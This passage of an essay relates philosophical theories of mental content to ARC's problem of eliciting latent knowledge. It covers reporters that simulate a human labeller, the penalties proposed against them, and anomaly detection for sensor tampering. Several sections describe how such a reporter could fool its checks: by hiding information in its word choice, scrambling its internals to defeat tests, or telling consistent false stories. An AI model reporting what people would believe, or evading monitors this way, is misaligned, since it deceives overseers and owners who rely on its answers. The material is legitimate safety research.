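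Christiano and colleagues would extend the operator's understanding with AI assistants trained by methods such as debate and iterated amplification, which try to break a hard task into pieces small enough for people to check directly.

This still fails if training acquires some knowledge with less computation than science does. This can happen because gradient descent changes a model in whatever way improves its forecasts, while people and their assistants make only changes that they understand. The difference matters because ARC wants a method that uses only slightly more computation than building the vault's AI would take without it. Within that limit, the assistants may not be able to teach people everything the predictor has learned.

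People could instead adopt whichever model of the world gives the best forecasts. Developers might find it with a speculative method called imitative generalization. They consider possible changes to the human model, train a system to predict what people would forecast after adopting each change, and search for the change that gives the best forecasts. If the search works, people gain whatever knowledge it can find with the available resources, whether or not they could have found it through science.

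But the winning model may not represent diamonds or robbers, which would leave people unable to label anything except the footage. Christiano and colleagues imagine, for example, an AI that makes long-range social forecasts from alien principles about memes, without referring to what individual people believe or want. They worry most about models whose structure is so messy that people would not recognise any concepts in it.

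| Source of the labels | Reporter that no longer fits | Reporter that still fits, or other obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A labeller with more sensors | One that follows a single sensor | One that simulates the labeller's use of all the sensors |
| The vault's operator | One that simulates an ordinary observer | One that reasons as well as it can within the human model |
| An operator with AI assistants | One that reasons within the original human model | One that reasons within the best model people can afford to reach |
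| People who adopt the best-forecasting model | One limited to what science can discover | People may be unable to label anything except the footage |

### The common intermediate

Dretske's solution suggests a common explanation for these failures, although neither he nor ARC offers it. His argument needs signs that have no single item between them and the state. The rat's two routes meet only at the snake on one side and at R on the other. The routes from the diamond to the label meet sooner:

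diamond → camera, scale, heat test or operator's plan → somebody's judgement → label

Adding routes on the left of this chain makes the judgement more accurate, which is valuable, but does not remove it. The labels still fit "somebody with this evidence would judge that the diamond is there" at least as well as they fit "the diamond is there".

Schulte's conditions don't help either. They are meant for the causes of a perceptual state, which lie on an input chain rather than a feedback chain. If we apply them to a feedback chain anyway, they select the wrong candidate, the labeller's judgement. The judgement is a single kind of event that precedes every "yes", unlike the toad's many alternative retinal patterns. That makes it about as natural as the diamond's being there, so the preference for immediacy selects the judgement, which is closer to the label. Strictly, it would select the pressing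 of the "yes" key, which is closer still.

One might object that different labellers are themselves independent signs. If three people label each scene, and each is wrong in 5% of scenes independently of the others, the majority is wrong in only

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7% of scenes. A reporter that copied one person's mistakes would match these labels less well than one that told the truth. This does help with careless or idiosyncratic errors. But the thefts that worry ARC are those that nobody can detect, and there the errors are not independent. All three people would be fooled by the same footage for the same reason, and a reporter that simulated what they have in common would lose nothing.

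Adding sensors also cannot supply an equivalent of the snake's bite. Like the toad's meal, the bite gives the animal feedback that does not depend on the signs it detected.

### Outcomes without a judge

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they would be better off with labels that recorded what really happened instead of what a person thought. Such labels would help most in scenes where people watching the footage could not tell what had happened. If the only recorded thefts are obvious ones, a human simulator fits the labels as well as before.

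Developers could stage trial runs, some with hidden thefts, and have a machine test the stone afterwards and label each run. Training would then penalise a reporter that simulated a person whenever the footage was misleading. But as with labels taken from a scale, the labels would record the test result instead of a person's judgement, and a reporter that learned to predict that result would be wrong about any fake that passes the test.

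With several tests, the developers have to decide how to combine them, and the obvious way to follow Dretske turns out badly. Suppose a fake has the right weight but conducts heat poorly, and a machine picks one of the two tests at random to determine the label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. No single test is then behind all the labels. A direct translator outputs 0 for this fake, and its average squared loss is

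0.5 × (0 − 1)² + 0.5 × (0 − 0)² = 0.5

A reporter that predicts the chance of a pass outputs 0.5 and has a loss of only 0.25. Training would favour the reporter that predicts test results over the one that reports the truth.

The labeller does better to write "yes" only if the stone passes every test. The translator then has no loss on this fake, and a reporter that predicts only the scale has a loss of 1. The drawback is a new common intermediate, "the stone passes every test", which is again a single item closer to the label than the diamond is. A laboratory-grown diamond of the same size and cut would pass both tests even though the owner's diamond was gone.

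Even so, it may be safer to have a reporter predict a test result than a person's belief. The machine is needed only in the trial runs, where developers can guard it and use tests too slow or expensive for everyday use. A planner that later searched for plans that get a "yes" would have to find one that left behind a stone good enough to pass the test, which is harder than faking a video. The approach is also limited in practice because developers must stage the thefts and can stage only those that they or their assistants know how to carry out, so the training data would still lack the most sophisticated plans.

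Christiano and colleagues conclude that, in the worst case, none of their strategies for improving the data is enough by itself, because some bad reporter will always fit the labels as well as the direct translator does. They therefore turn to penalties on the reporter.

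## Rules for choosing between candidates that fit equally well

A bad reporter can fit even improved labels as well as the direct translator does, just as the worm and its impression on the toad's retina fit the facts about natural selection equally well. A rule that prefers one candidate for a reason other than fit can break such a tie. Karen Neander proposed such a rule for choosing between contents, and Christiano and colleagues proposed several for choosing between reporters.

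### Neander's rule

Neander's rule compares two candidate contents, Q and C. As Garson states it, if Q carries information about C but C does not carry information about Q, the content is C.

A worm-shaped impression on the retina carries information about the worm that caused it, but not the other way round, so the rule selects the worm. For the same reason, it selects the impression over the nerve activity that follows it, and the worm over the light it reflects. Repeated use of the rule leads to the worm from any starting point on this causal chain.

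This works only if an effect carries information about its cause but not the reverse. On most statistical measures, information runs both ways, since a worm and an impression each make the other more likely. Neander therefore needs a causal notion of information. Her rule then amounts to choosing the earliest cause in the chain that the detector has the function of responding to.

The restriction to functions matters because the causal chain starts before the worm. Rain, for example, may have brought the worm to the surface. Neander can presumably exclude the rain, because catching worms helped toads regardless of the weather.

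This restriction does not help in Schulte's example of insects that turn red after eating potassium, because the toad's detector also has the function of responding to potassium. The redness carries information about the potassium and not the reverse, so the rule selects the potassium instead of the visible surface property that Neander wanted.

She might reply with the test Balthazar describes for shape and food value, which uses objects that have one property but not the other. The toad's cells would respond to a red insect without potassium but not to an insect full of potassium that had failed to turn red, so they respond to the redness.

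But a similar test would select the retinal impression over the worm, because the cells respond to an impression without a worm but not to a worm that leaves no impression. Neander could answer that her test applies only to two properties of a single thing, which the worm and the impression are not. But then the result depends on whether we describe the insect's potassium and its colour as two properties of one insect or as two steps in a causal chain, and Schulte's story fits both descriptions.

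### The diamond and the belief

In the vault example, the diamond is there, the footage shows it, and so the labeller believes it is there. Her belief carries information about the diamond, but not the reverse. Neander's rule therefore selects the diamond as what "yes" is about, whereas Schulte's preference for immediate causes selects the labeller's judgement.

The rule can also assign content that is too distal in the vault example. If a trapdoor stopped a thief, the diamond is still there because the trapdoor worked, so "yes" might mean that the vault's defences worked. Like Schulte's conditions, the rule is not meant for a feedback chain. To apply it there, we would have to assume that the reporter's later answers get their content from the events that shaped its weights.

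Even if we grant all this, the rule gives the same result for both reporters, because it compares a belief with a diamond and does not depend on how either reporter works. The simulator's wrong answers now count as errors about the diamond, but we still don't know which reporter we have. Developers could not train on the rule either, because gradient descent requires a quantity that changes with the weights, and the relation between a person's belief and a diamond is the same whatever the weights are.

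### Complexity

Friedl and colleagues showed that even perfect feedback on a model's behaviour does not guarantee honesty, so a rule that favours the direct translator must use something other than the reporter's answers. The penalties that Christiano and colleagues consider depend on how the reporter computes those answers.

The first proposed rule is to penalise complexity. A human simulator needs the labeller's whole model of the world, a method of inference and a way to extract the footage from the predictor. A translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Developers could increase this difference in complexity by training a reporter to answer a single question, such as which places contain diamonds. The translator would then need only a few concepts, but the simulator would still need most of the labeller's model.

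The penalty can still favour the simulator when the predictor is very large, because the translator may have to grow with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends on the labeller's model and not on the predictor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator takes 50 million bits to describe, and that a translator that counts the people in a room takes 1 million if the predictor has nodes for people. If the translator's size trebles with each step down to rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields, it will take 3, 9, 27 and 81 million bits respectively. The penalty would then favour the simulator if the predictor works with fields.

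Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is not realistic and that the physical world is only finitely complex. But they think it is plausible that translating from today's deep-learning models is already complicated.

Mistakes in the labels can also outweigh a preference for simplicity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where the best solution minimises the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to describe the data with its help. The theory predicts that a learner will start with simple shortcuts and move to a more complex solution only when there is enough data for the bits saved in describing the data to exceed the extra bits needed to describe the solution. In tests on partly artificial data, neural networks moved through the same series of solutions as an ideal compressor.

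With the vault, both reporters fit perfect labels equally well, so this rule picks the simpler one however many labels there are. Now suppose the translator is simpler by 2,000 bits, but a reflection fools the labeller in 2% of scenes, as in the earlier example. Correcting the translator's description of the labels for those mistakes takes about 0.14 bits per label, so after some 14,000 labels the simulator gives the shorter total description. More data of the same kind therefore makes the problem worse.

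Ordinary training also may not favour the truth as the simpler account. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured the probability each model gave to the correct solution as a share of the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one his error generator could have produced. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

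When the errors were random, models with 86 million parameters scored 59%. When a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, they scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where the two solutions were equally long. Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, also scored close to 50% when the errors followed such a rule.

Krestnikov then made a false rule more complex by having it use a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. If models preferred the rule with the shorter description, the share for the correct solution should have risen with the size of the table. It was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. The test is imperfect because the models also learned the larger tables less well and because it did not involve a reporter. But a labeller who makes the same mistake whenever she sees a reflection is more like the single false rule than like the random errors,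 and these models showed little or no tendency to filter out such a rule.

### Computing time

A simulator has to run inference through the labeller's whole net to answer even one question, whereas a translator may only need to look up a few of the predictor's results. This suggests a penalty on computing time. Looking things up can also be slow if the predictor has 10 trillion nodes, but the translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to start again in the labeller's net. This advantage may grow with the size of the predictor.

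The penalty fails if inference in the labeller's net is easy in all the training scenes. The simulator then needs only a fixed amount of computation, and the translator needs more than that if the predictor is large enough. Adding questions that require extremely hard inference, such as decrypting a message without the key, would not help the translator, because the predictor could not answer them either.

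Developers would need correctly labelled questions that are hard to answer within the labeller's model but that the predictor has already answered. Christiano and colleagues cannot rule out that someone could build such a dataset. They think speed penalties give the translator a real advantage, but not enough to solve the problem. Neither Marty and colleagues nor Krestnikov tested a penalty on computing time.

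### Which parts of the predictor the reporter reads

A third penalty, on reading states that the predictor computes late, fails when a robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. What a viewer will believe is then settled before it is settled whether the diamond will be stolen.

People returned to this idea when the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals in early 2022. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A proposal earned a prize if it avoided all the counterexamples already published. The judges then described a new counterexample, or a variant of an old one, for each of the main families of proposals.

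Several entrants proposed limiting how many of the predictor's internal values the reporter could read, hoping that the few values needed for a true answer would be too few to reconstruct the footage. If the reporter chooses which values to read, the problem in the robber's case returns, because determining what a viewer will believe may take fewer values than answering truthfully. If developers fix the choice in advance, an honest reporter may lack the values it needs, since the predictor might, for example, keep a list of sentences in some internal language and store each new fact wherever there is room. Choosing values at random fails if a simulator needs far fewer values than a translator, because almost any selection that is enough for translation will also be enough for simulation.

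Christiano and colleagues also propose penalising a reporter according to the logarithm of the number of predictors with which it gives plausible answers. This is meant to penalise the simulator, which can work with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way.

A simulator can escape this penalty by memorising the right predictor. It checks whether it has that predictor, simulates the labeller if so, and otherwise gives nonsense. It then works with only one predictor, at the cost of storing a description of it. Some invented numbers show when that is worthwhile. Let the score, which training tries to keep low, be

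score = bits to describe the reporter + 10 × log₂(number of predictors it works with)

Suppose the translator takes 5,000 bits to describe and works with 8 predictors, while the ordinary simulator takes 2,000 bits and works with 2^(0.9N) predictors, where N is the number of bits it takes to describe the predictor.

| Bits to describe the predictor | Translator | Ordinary simulator | Simulator that memorises the predictor |
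|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5,030 | 9,002,000 | 1,002,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,030 | 11,000 | 3,000 |

The penalty strongly favours the translator when the predictor takes a million bits to describe, but it favours the memorising simulator when the predictor takes only a thousand. Translation could be complicated even from a predictor with a short description, such as an enormous model of physics that applies the same few laws to every atom. Christiano and colleagues still regard this penalty as one of their more promising ones, because a reporter will usually be much simpler than its predictor.

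Other entrants proposed looking for signs that a reporter contains a model of the labeller, for instance by testing how easily another program could predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal states. The Alignment Research Center replied that a simulator could have a scrambled internal structure that defeats such tests. If simulation is much simpler than translation, even a scrambled simulator may be simpler than a translator.

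### Consistency

The last penalty in the original paper compares a reporter's answers across scenes. Suppose two scenes are almost identical, but the tampering is obvious in only one of them. If the reporter mentions tampering only in that scene, a person may suspect that it reports only what people can see. A simulator that treats each scene separately would often fail such checks. To pass them, it might have to consider a huge number of other scenes before each answer, and answering honestly could then be the consistent strategy that needs the least computation.

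The counterexample is a reporter that computes whatever will look consistent to a person. In the earlier example of the robber's screen, it might answer that the screen jammed on the tenth attempt, to explain why that theft, unlike the first nine, seems not to have happened. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some consistent false story is always available, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They also think that finding one may take little computation, since the amount needed depends mostly on the labeller's model and need not grow with the predictor. They consider this argument far from conclusive.

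One prize-winning proposal replaced the human checks with a mathematical condition: the reporter's answers should change only slightly when the predictor's state changes slightly. But if the predictor stores sentences, inserting "not" changes its state only slightly, while an honest answer should change completely.

Recent experiments with language models show that consistency can favour something other than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several ways of getting true answers without labels for the task. One of them, contrast-consistent search, makes two versions of each question, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and looks for a direction in the model's internal states along which the two versions get confident, opposite scores.

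Truth reverses when an answer changes from "Yes" to "No", but so do other features. In one test, the model had to tell correct solutions to school mathematics problems from incorrect ones, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. Whether the character agrees reverses in the same way. The methods performed worse when the researchers added the most noticeable features of this kind. On a set of political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy. Probes trained on labelled easy examples were also unreliable, and combining methods helped only partly.

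Searching for consistent labels also cannot find a concept that is not prominent in the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, and a method that searches for coherent labels did no better than guessing. On another task, where models far outperform people, human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set.

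These experiments support the suspicion that a reporter can satisfy a consistency rule without tracking the truth. However, they did not compare a translator with a simulator, and their checks were simpler than those Christiano and colleagues have in mind.

### Answers that vary and answers that help

When two scenes have identical footage but different facts, only the direct translator's answers differ. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state.

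The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could use that state as a random seed, a number that a program uses to make arbitrary choices. The reporter would estimate how likely the labeller would consider each possibility, then use the seed to pick one. When the labeller is certain, the seed makes no difference, so the reporter still fits the easy training labels. When she is unsure, its answers vary but have no connection with the facts.

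As an example, suppose that 100 scenes have the same footage, 30 of them contain thefts, and the labeller puts the chance of theft at 30%. An ordinary simulator answers "yes, it is there" every time and is right in 70 scenes. The random-seed reporter answers "no" in about 30 scenes, but on average only 9 of those contain a theft. It is right in about 58 scenes, so rewarding variety has produced a less accurate reporter.

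An obvious fix is to reward answers that are useful as well as varied. Sixteen of the listed prizewinning entries or teams did this, most often by having a second AI system use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state. Random answers would not help much with that. But a reporter could hide information in its choice of words, as two people might by agreeing that "certainly" means one thing and "of course" another. Developers could restrict the reporter to fixed answers and check them for consistency, but it could then hide the information in answers that nobody can check, such as those about events on the far side of the moon. Developers could stop asking about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage doesn't settle whether it has happened either.

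### Starting from an honest reporter

Other entrants hoped to begin with a predictor so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer, then improve it in small steps and penalise only the change in the reporter at each step. Converting a translator into a simulator requires some fixed minimum change, so if the steps are small enough, updating the translator should always require less change. According to the Alignment Research Center, many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained early on to be honest will stay honest.

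The argument assumes that the reporter can change as gradually as the predictor. But a predictor might acquire a second, different way of forecasting and give it little weight at first. An honest reporter would need a whole new translation for it straight away, and it might take less to add a simulator for that part alone. The reporter could then translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate the labeller for the rest.

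A related proposal trains a model to imitate a series of increasingly careful labellers, in the hope that it will extrapolate from them to the truth. The model might instead imitate a labeller who is better than any in the training data but still fallible. Marking each example with its labeller's place in the series would help to prevent this. But the model might then learn what kind of process produces examples with each mark, and behave badly when given a mark that the process never produces.

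*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests a version of this on one-digit sums. A language model had to decide whether a user's answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1 point, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible an imaginary judge was. The prompt stated the judge's suggestibility, which was never below 50% in training. After training, the researchers set it to 0%. Accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without this information. The gain came from six of the nine training runs. In the other three, the model kept agreeing with users too often.

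This is encouraging, because the model had never trained with such a strict judge. But a completely strict judge makes no mistakes on one-digit sums, so the experiment cannot show whether the model had extended the series to the truth or only to a stricter judge. Telling these apart would require questions that even the strictest judge gets wrong.

### Reasons to expect the truth

A rule of interpretation changes only the content we assign to a state, while a training penalty can change which reporter we get. Either way, we have to explain why the rule or penalty should favour the right candidate. Choosing by distance along a causal chain gives the right content in the toad case but not, by Neander's own standards, in the potassium case. Simplicity may favour the direct translator when the predictor is small, but not when it is enormous.

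Philosophers can check a rule against cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as the toad's retina. Artiga also asks that a rule be principled and not just remove unwanted candidates. Developers could accept an unprincipled penalty if it reliably produced direct translators. But they can check the reporter's answers only where they know what happened, and success there is not enough reason to trust the penalty elsewhere.

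The counterexamples to the penalties are all worst cases. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists even for the worst case.

Another approach is to build the distinction between fact and belief into the predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design with one form of statement for facts and another for what people say or write. A user can then ask for the probability that the diamond is there, instead of the probability that someone would say so. The predictor must also describe in ordinary language the hidden causes it relies on. The paper presents this as a partial remedy, because the predictor might still hold beliefs it cannot express in such statements.

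## What the answer is for

Neander's rule and the penalties on reporters don't depend on how anyone uses a representation or an answer. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau explain content by how a representation is used. Their approach gives a simple reason why a frog's state is about the fly. Applied to the reporter, it makes the content of an answer depend on which user we have in mind.

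### Producers and consumers

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the idea with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys, which have different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey that hears the leopard call runs into a tree, while the eagle call makes it look up and the snake call makes it look down. In Millikan's terms, the monkey that calls is the producer and the monkey that responds is the consumer. Papineau holds that the eagle call means "eagle" because looking up is the appropriate response to an eagle, even if clouds and low-flying aeroplanes often set off the call. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements.

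His general formula has four parts:

- R is the representation.
- B is the behaviour with which the consumer responds to R.
- E is the end that the consumer has the function of achieving.
- C is the condition that ensures that B achieves E.

R then represents C. In the frog's case, R is the state of its brain, B is a snap of the tongue, and E is getting food into the frog. The snap gets food into the frog only if there is food where the tongue lands, so the state represents food rather than a retinal image, which would not feed the frog. Millikan describes the content as "frog food", which in a pond is often a fly.

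How often each cause sets off a representation doesn't affect its content. Suppose clouds cause 95 of every 100 eagle calls and eagles cause only 5. A theory that selects the most probable cause would wrongly give "cloud" as the content. Looking up at a cloud is wasted effort, and only the 5 calls caused by eagles help the monkeys to survive. Papineau compares the calls to sperm, which have the function of fertilising eggs although nearly all of them die first.

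A reporter's answer about a new scene has no history of its own, so it cannot have a function the way a heart does. But Millikan (1989) allows a thing to derive a function from whatever produced it, so the answer could get one from the reporter.

### Normal explanations

Millikan finds the content of the frog's state by considering the past occasions on which snapping helped frogs to survive and reproduce, and asking how the state had to correspond to the world for that to happen. A Normal explanation describes how the mechanism worked on those occasions. Light from a fly formed an image on the retina, certain cells responded, the tongue struck where the fly was, and the frog swallowed it. Millikan capitalizes "Normal" because she uses it in a special sense that has nothing to do with how often something happens.

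An end can also be achieved by luck. In one of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off because it believes there is water in a stream. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way and quenches its thirst. The belief is still false, because the belief's function was to guide the monkey according to whether there was water in the stream.

The retinal image is also part of the Normal explanation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, food is no use to a frog that can't detect it, so the conditions for success may include the image. Papineau's formula suggests a reply, because C only has to make B succeed, and the image's role is to help bring about R. The frog usually needs the image in order to snap, but once it snaps, food in the right place is enough to feed it, even if a stray nerve signal caused the snap.

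That reply excludes the image, but the frog's success also requires other things, such as oxygen and gravity. Millikan can exclude these because they do not vary with the frog's state. But the fly may be infected, or a crow may be nearby, and either could mean that snapping does the frog no good. The content could then become "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby", and so on. Martínez (2010), in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, calls this the Output Problem. He objects that an animal looking for a mate would represent something like "fertile mate that will not die before reproducing". Theories that start from what an animal can detect have the opposite problem, the Input Problem, because they give contents too close to the sense organs.

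Papineau responds by giving each part of an animal a specific function, the most immediate effect the part is supposed to have. The heart has done its job if it pumps blood, even if the lungs fail to put oxygen in it. Similarly, the frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught food, whatever the crow does next. This removes many of the remote conditions, but the result depends on how we divide up the animal. Papineau accepts that different parts may have states with different contents.

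A story by the philosopher Paul Pietroski shows that what a state is used for can differ greatly from what it detects. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see something red, which happens to keep them away from the snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf about, because the absence of snorf is what made climbing the hill useful. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly join a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag among them. Millikan accepts this consequence, arguing that what a state represents need not be what causes it. She argues that otherwise a tortoise could not think that there is food somewhere, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

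### Three users of the reporter's answer

In the vault example, at least three things could count as the user of a "yes". The training program uses it to calculate the loss. The planner uses it to select a plan. The people who rely on the vault use it to decide whether to let the plan go ahead.

| User | End | Condition that ensures success after "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Loss calculation | A low loss | The label is "yes", which almost always means that the labeller believes the diamond is there |
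| Planner | Depends on why the planner exists | Nothing, the diamond's safety or people's approval |
| People who rely on the vault | Keeping the diamond | The diamond will still be there |

The loss calculation makes "yes" mean roughly what the labeller believes. It arguably isn't a consumer, since it measures the gap between answer and label equally well whatever the answer is. It is more like natural selection than like the frog's prey-catching system. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that a theory can base content on benefits without mentioning a consumer. Here the benefit is a low loss, which preserves the reporter's weights, and "yes" gets a low loss when the label is "yes".

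The planner is harder to classify. If its purpose is only to find a plan that gets a "yes", every "yes" serves that purpose, whatever the world is like, and the answer has no content. If its purpose is to protect the diamond, "yes" means that the diamond will be safe under the plan. Developers presumably built the planner to protect diamonds. But if they also adjusted it until people approved of the results, approval explains why it works as it does, and the content of "yes" shifts back towards what people believe.

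The owner cannot wear or sell a false belief that the diamond is safe, just as a frog cannot eat a retinal image. Her use of the answer therefore gives it the content "the diamond will be there". The Output Problem arises here too, because keeping the diamond may not make her rich if the price of diamonds collapses. Papineau would reply that a desire has its own specific end, so her desire to keep the diamond has fulfilled its function if she still has it, even if it doesn't make her rich.

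On this reading, a human simulator is rather like a kimu. It responds to what a person would believe, but its answers are about the diamond, so they are false when that belief would be false.

We may not be entitled to treat the owner as the consumer of the reporter's answers. In Millikan's theory, producer and consumer have adapted to each other, and the consumer's past successes help explain why both exist. But the reporter's weights are fixed before any owner relies on it, so the owner's later success can't explain them.

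Selection could continue after training if developers kept the reporters that served owners well and withdrew the others. Suppose they install direct translators in 1,000 vaults and human simulators in another 1,000, and in each group the planner proposes 10 plans that would let a thief swap the diamond for a good fake. The translators answer "no", and the owners reject all 10 plans. The simulators answer "yes", and 10 owners lose their diamonds. If three of those owners later take the stone to a jeweller, the developers receive three complaints about simulators and none about translators. Those complaints would affect which reporters are kept, as meals affect which frogs survive. But a frog that catches no food starves whether or not anyone notices, whereas if nobody has a stone checked, the two kinds of reporter seem equally good and the thefts have no effect on which is kept.

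A simpler justification is that developers make the reporter for the owner. A fuel gauge is for showing how much fuel is in the tank because its makers intended that. Philosophers who want to explain how minds have content can't rely on intentions, since an intention already has content. Engineers don't have to explain that, so they can say that the reporter is supposed to tell the owner about the diamond and that a simulator is defective.

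This justifies a standard for judging the reporter, but it gives no reason to expect that the reporter will meet it. A fuel gauge with a jammed needle still has the function of measuring fuel. To learn whether the needle is jammed, one has to find out how it moves, and the Normal explanation is more useful for that than the content it helps to determine.

### Why there is a diamond on the screen

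Suppose the predictor forecasts that the screen will show a diamond. There are at least two ways for that to come about:

diamond stays on pedestal → light from diamond → camera → diamond on screen

thief takes diamond and puts up a picture → light from picture → camera → diamond on screen

The two forecasts may be identical in every pixel. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center proposed in November 2022, is meant to distinguish them by how the model produces them. Developers would start with training scenes that contain no tampering, so that the diamond appears on the screen only because it is there. They would look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights and inputs, of why the model so often forecasts a diamond in these scenes. They would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast for a new plan, and flag the plan if it did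 not.

More generally, let f(x) be a number calculated from the model's output on input x, such as how strongly it forecasts an intact diamond, and let E[f] be its average over the training set. For a new input x*, developers would ask how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in f across the training set. This is different from looking for unusual inputs, because a model may process a strange input in the usual way or a familiar-looking one in a new way.

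In the first chain above, which is the usual explanation, the image is stable because the diamond's atoms keep a stable arrangement that reflects light in the same way from one moment to the next. In the second, the diamond is gone, and the image is stable because someone prepared a matching picture. If the model accounts for the picture, its forecast should now come from the part of its calculation that concerns the picture. The Alignment Research Center argues that the usual explanation would fail even for a replica with every atom in the right place. Diamonds normally stay the same because small disturbances do not rearrange their atoms. With the replica, there was an enormous disturbance, which a thief carefully arranged so that everything would look the same afterwards.

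This is close to Millikan's approach, although the center does not draw the comparison. Both start with a set of past successes, explain how they came about, and compare a new case with them. Millikan's explanation includes the frog's pond as well as its brain. The center's explanation covers only the model's calculation. It need not mention training, because the weights screen off the training process from the model's behaviour. History affects only the choice of scenes to explain.

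They also treat unusual successes differently. If a frog catches an edible insect that none of its ancestors met, "frog food" is still true of the insect. A detector that compares explanations might flag the equivalent case in the vault. The diamond can appear safe because nobody tried to steal it, because a clever defence stopped the thief, or because someone tampered with the sensors. If the training scenes contain no attempted thefts, the second and third reasons are both new to the detector, and it may be as likely to flag a successful defence as a fake picture.

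Including some attempted thefts would help, but the threshold then matters. The proposal allows for a small share of undetected tampering in training, at most ε. It treats a set of reasons as possibly the complete set of good ones if the set accounts for at least 1 − ε of the cases in which the diamond appears safe. It flags a new case if any such set fails to explain it. Here is an example with invented numbers:

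| Reason the diamond appears safe | Share in training | Flagged if ε = 0.5% | Flagged if ε = 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95.0% | No | No |
| A locked door stops the thief | 4.5% | No | No |
| A trapdoor stops the thief | 0.3% | Yes | No |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |

If ε is 0.5%, the first two reasons cover enough of the cases, so the trapdoor is as suspect as the tampering. If ε is 0.25%, they no longer suffice, because without the trapdoor only 99.7% of the cases would be explained. Developers therefore need a good estimate of how much tampering slipped into the training set. A completely new defence would still set off the alarm.

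As a remedy, the center suggests using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond. The diamond still explains their agreement when a new defence works, but not when a thief fools each sensor separately. The detector would look for the earliest point where the causal histories of the two readings normally meet, and check whether those of the new readings also pass through it.

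Dretske used two senses in much the same way. His argument failed for the labels because the labeller's judgement comes between all the sensors and the label. That problem doesn't arise here, because the argument has to explain the pair of forecast readings, and no labeller helps to produce them. But nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough to test the idea on a real model, and the center had mostly set this remedy aside until it had such a definition.

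### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have tried simpler detectors that do not need explanations. In 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reported tests of many detectors that compare a model's internal features in new cases with those in training. The detectors distinguished the two sets of cases well on some tasks but not on all. Unusual internal activity is only a rough sign of an unusual reason, so these detectors' failures are only weak evidence against the original idea.

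The Alignment Research Center has moved to an earlier step, understanding why a trained model gets a low loss at all. Its 2026 piece *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* listed anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, "mostly on the back burner". Nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the piece's author could not spell out how it would work.

Most of the work now concerns mechanistic estimation, which means predicting a model's average behaviour from its weights rather than running it on samples and assuming that other inputs will give similar results. The researchers conjecture that, for networks with random weights, there is always such a method that does at least as well as sampling. They have one that beats sampling for a simple type of network, and have launched a public contest to improve on it. Trained networks are harder because training gives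 the weights a structure that random weights lack. The center admits that it does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this structure.

Christiano returned as the center's executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives that less than an even chance. He puts the chance of achieving the most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still believes that explanations would let developers define a loss by the causes of what they observe, but says the center has not spent much time on this recently because it may be unable to find the explanations. Developers therefore have a reasonable description of what to look for in the vault example,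 but no method of finding it.

### What it takes for a model to know

Christiano and colleagues' informal criteria for when a model "knows" a fact already tied knowledge to causes. The main criterion is that the model has a feature whose correlation with the fact lowers the loss, which resembles a teleosemantic condition. Other criteria are that the fact has observable effects that people roughly understand, and that the model understands how people talk about the fact.

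Unlike Millikan and Papineau, they start with a question that specifies which fact is at issue, so they do not have to choose between the diamond and its image. One feature may meet their criteria for several things. That would be a defect in a theory of content, but it is harmless in a test of knowledge, because a model can know about both the diamond and the footage.

Their criterion that different facts would have given the model's output a much higher loss can be applied to a particular case. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture in front of the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts a diamond on the screen. We can change one fact at a time and see whether the forecast would still have been right:

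| Situation | What the screen shows | Forecast of a diamond on screen |
|---|---|---|
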